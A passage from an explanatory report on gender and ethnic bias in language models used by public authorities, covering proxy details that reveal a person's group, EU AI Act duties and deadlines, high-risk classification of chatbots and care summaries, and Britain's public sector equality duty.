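Checking word by word would also miss the most worrying fault in the care summaries. A summary may describe someone as "independent" when the file mentions poor mobility. The word is not prejudiced, and a judge that reads only the summary cannot detect the omission. A more suitable check would generate the summary twice, once with the gender reversed, and flag any need that appears in only one version. This would require generating twice as many summaries, and a social worker would still have to decide which version is right.

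### Hiding gender and origin

Removing names works when nothing else reveals the group. In two of the hiring tests described earlier, the advantage for women disappeared or nearly disappeared without names. But real files contain other details that hint at the group, and several weak hints can together be a strong indication.

In an invented example, a job centre serves equal numbers of women and men. One file mentions part-time work, which is three times as common in the women's files as in the men's, a break to care for a parent, which is twice as common, and a course in office administration, which is four times as common. If the three details are independent, the odds that the file describes a woman are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. In practice such details tend to occur together, so the true probability would be lower, but a model could still make a good guess at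 the person's gender.

Removing a name can also come too late. The German CVs described earlier still contained gendered wording after researchers had deleted the names, because the models had received the names before writing the CVs. An authority that wants neutral text should therefore remove the name before the model writes.

Removing the proxies as well would delete information about part-time work, courses and career breaks that an adviser needs. Origin can be just as hard to hide, because a school certificate from Aleppo reveals it, and so does a question in Arabic, which the system has to answer in Arabic.

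Some users also need answers that take account of details related to their gender or migration background. A pregnant woman who asks about warehouse work needs information about limits on lifting, and a jobseeker with a temporary residence permit needs to know whether it allows the job. Someone who is still learning German may need an interpreter for an appointment. If the system hides these details, it gives these three users the same answer as everyone else, which is wrong for them.

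A better rule is to use each detail only where it is relevant. A job centre's software could check separately whether a person's residence status allows them to take a course, and withhold that status from the model that suggests which course suits them. The Berufsinfomat did part of this by rewriting questions neutrally before the search. Separating the details is harder with free text, because users put everything into one message.

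An authority that hides applicants' gender and origin from the model may still need to record them, because without those records it cannot compare how real applicants fare across these groups.

### What a purchaser can change

The evidence favours reducing bias early in training, because it appears in the first few per cent of pretraining and corrections to a finished model often leave some of it in place. But even a large city cannot commission a newly pretrained model, and waiting for developers to produce a less biased one would not help this year's applicants.

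Choosing a different model may help more than any correction. A council that had tested both Gemma and Llama 3 on care records could have avoided Gemma's gender bias without understanding its cause. Such a test needs 1,234 summaries per model if it uses the 617 pairs of records from the London study and one length limit.

The purchaser also controls the instructions, the documents the chatbot searches, the details it passes to the model and the checks on its answers. It can set conditions in the contract, most importantly that the supplier names the model, announces any change of version and allows new tests before the change takes effect. The last condition is needed because a new version may have a different bias, even if the old one tested well.

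Such tests have to use the authority's own task and cover origin as well as gender. If many authorities included the same tests in their tenders, developers would also have a commercial reason to fix the bias earlier.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists their uses, and three of the areas directly concern this subject:

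- Employment, including systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A public employment agency that used a language model to shortlist people for vacancies would fall under this.
- Essential public benefits and services, where a system evaluates whether a person is eligible, or helps to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- Migration, asylum and border control, including systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

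Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against any they find. They must also document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must first assess its effect on fundamental rights, and must tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. A city that develops its own system on a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name counts as its provider and has the same duties.

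Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, it postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months. As of December 2026, these are the dates that matter most:

| Date | What applies |
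|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for employment, public benefits, migration and asylum |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

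Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date for the listed areas, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* mentions the 2030 date. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that the delay does not cover the duty for systems that interact directly with people. A municipal chatbot must therefore already identify itself as AI, unless this is obvious.

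European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others are published, authorities have no official benchmark for how much bias is acceptable.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion and health as special categories and generally forbids processing such data without a specific legal basis. Gender and nationality are not special categories. This difference can make discrimination against ethnic groups harder to detect than discrimination against women.

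The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. The amending regulation extends this permission to providers of other systems and to the organisations that use them, because bias can arise there too. Its example is tools that assess applications for public permits. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that these additional providers and organisations may use such data only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The legislators postponed the high-risk duties but not this permission.

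An authority may rely on it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A matched-pair test with invented applicants contains no personal data, so it needs no special permission and is the natural first step. Authorities need real records for questions they cannot answer with such a test, such as whether people with a Syrian family history wait longer for a course because they describe their experience differently.

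### What the training-data summary offers

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template from July 2025, they list the main public datasets and the main web domains from which they collected text, and state whether they used data from users or other models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

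A summary of the training data is better for a purchaser than secrecy, but it is of little use for detecting bias. It may show that much of the text came from Common Crawl or a particular forum. It does not have to state how often the text portrays women as engineers or what the text associates with *Migrationshintergrund*. Even if it did, filtering and post-training would make the model's behaviour hard to predict. An authority can use the summary to ask its supplier better questions, such as how much of the text is in German.

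### Is an information chatbot high-risk?

The European Commission addressed the boundary in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the final version was due by the end of the year, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding. Their general part, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

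Under the draft, the provider first checks whether the system's intended purpose is on the list. If it is, the system can still be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares an assessment without materially influencing the outcome. Providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate aspects such as their health or work performance, is never exempt.

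The draft's examples for public benefits show where the Commission would draw the line:

| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Ranks people for limited hours of home care | High-risk |
| Answers a case worker's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Answers a case worker's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
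| Summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits | Exempt if the case worker reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant | Exempt if the case worker was present and can check the summary |

An ordinary information chatbot would usually fall outside the list. A chatbot that explains the general rules for housing benefit and links to the form does not evaluate any particular person. A careers chatbot probably falls outside the list too. The draft counts employment and training services among essential services, but suggesting an occupation does not select a candidate or decide who may take a course.

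The opposite argument is that such a chatbot is high-risk because users ask it for individual assessments. Someone who enters their rent, income and number of children and asks "Do I qualify?" wants to know about their own case. Under the draft, evaluating eligibility is enough to make a system high-risk, even if it has no part in the later decision. A chatbot that tells an eligible mother she earns too much may stop her from applying, and then no case worker will see the mistake. Its provider could reply that only the intended purpose counts. That reply is convincing if the chatbot declines to assess individual cases and refers people to the office, but much less so if the city advertises it as a way to check one's entitlement.

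### Summaries are a harder case

Several arguments support the draft's lenient treatment of summarising tools. A summary contains no recommendation, the original remains available, and a person makes the decision. If the full set of duties applied to every summary, small authorities might give up tools that leave staff more time for clients.

But the draft's position is hard to reconcile with its own reasoning. According to the draft, a system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement and therefore does more than a narrow procedural task. A system that summarises documents makes the same judgement about every sentence it leaves out. When Gemma left out a woman's illnesses, it changed what a care manager would know about the case. And if a model reads notes on a woman's mobility and describes her as "independent", a lawyer could argue that it has evaluated her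 health, which would be profiling.

The exemption also depends on checks that may not happen. The draft states that adding human involvement does not by itself make a system low-risk, yet it exempts summaries if a case worker reviews the information. Some British social workers only skim AI drafts, and a colleague who later takes over the file cannot check the summary from memory because they were not present at the conversation.

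On balance, the case for treating care and asylum summaries as high-risk is stronger than the draft suggests, at least where the reader normally relies on the summary alone. The draft's own rules could support this, because they treat linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A summary that feeds an automatic ranking for home care would therefore lose its exemption.

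A system's risk classification does not determine whether unequal treatment is lawful. EU equality law prohibits discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in areas such as employment, social protection and education, whether a person or a low-risk chatbot causes it. But the directive on ethnic origin does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so treating someone worse because of a Turkish name can raise different legal questions from treating them worse because of a Turkish passport.

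### Britain's equality duty

The AI Act does not govern British councils, but the public sector equality duty has applied to them since 2011. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities in England, Scotland and Wales must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The protected characteristics include sex, pregnancy and maternity, and race, which covers nationality and ethnic or national origins but not immigration status as such.

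The duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions and does not guarantee equal results, but it can require testing. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition software in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that the manufacturer might want to do this, but held that the police still had their own duty to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

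A council that buys a summarising tool can likewise run a matched-pair test on old case notes, even if the training text is secret. After the published findings on Gemma, a council would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

The duty is weaker in immigration. When the Home Office carries out immigration and nationality functions, it does not have to consider advancing equality of opportunity with regard to nationality, ethnic or national origins, religion or age. It must still consider the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, which is reason enough to test whether asylum summaries leave out more information for some nationalities than for others.

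### What public registers reveal

Citizens can challenge a system only if they know it exists. In Britain, public bodies publish algorithmic transparency records that describe their tools, how they use them and which risks they have considered. Central government departments must publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Publication is voluntary for councils, so there may be no record for a model they use to summarise care files.

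AlgorithmWatch also used Germany's *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI opportunities") and a Swiss project database. It found that all three helped identify tools but provided limited evidence of how those tools influence decisions. The registers describe systems, but a chatbot's effect also depends on what officials type into it. AlgorithmWatch asked Germany's digital ministry for the minister's prompts and learned that he had used no chatbots in his official role, although he had told a newspaper that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

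Entries can also become outdated quickly. Redbox, a British government tool for summarising documents, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down in favour of commercial products. The AI Act will add a European database of high-risk systems, but its entries on migration and asylum will not be public.
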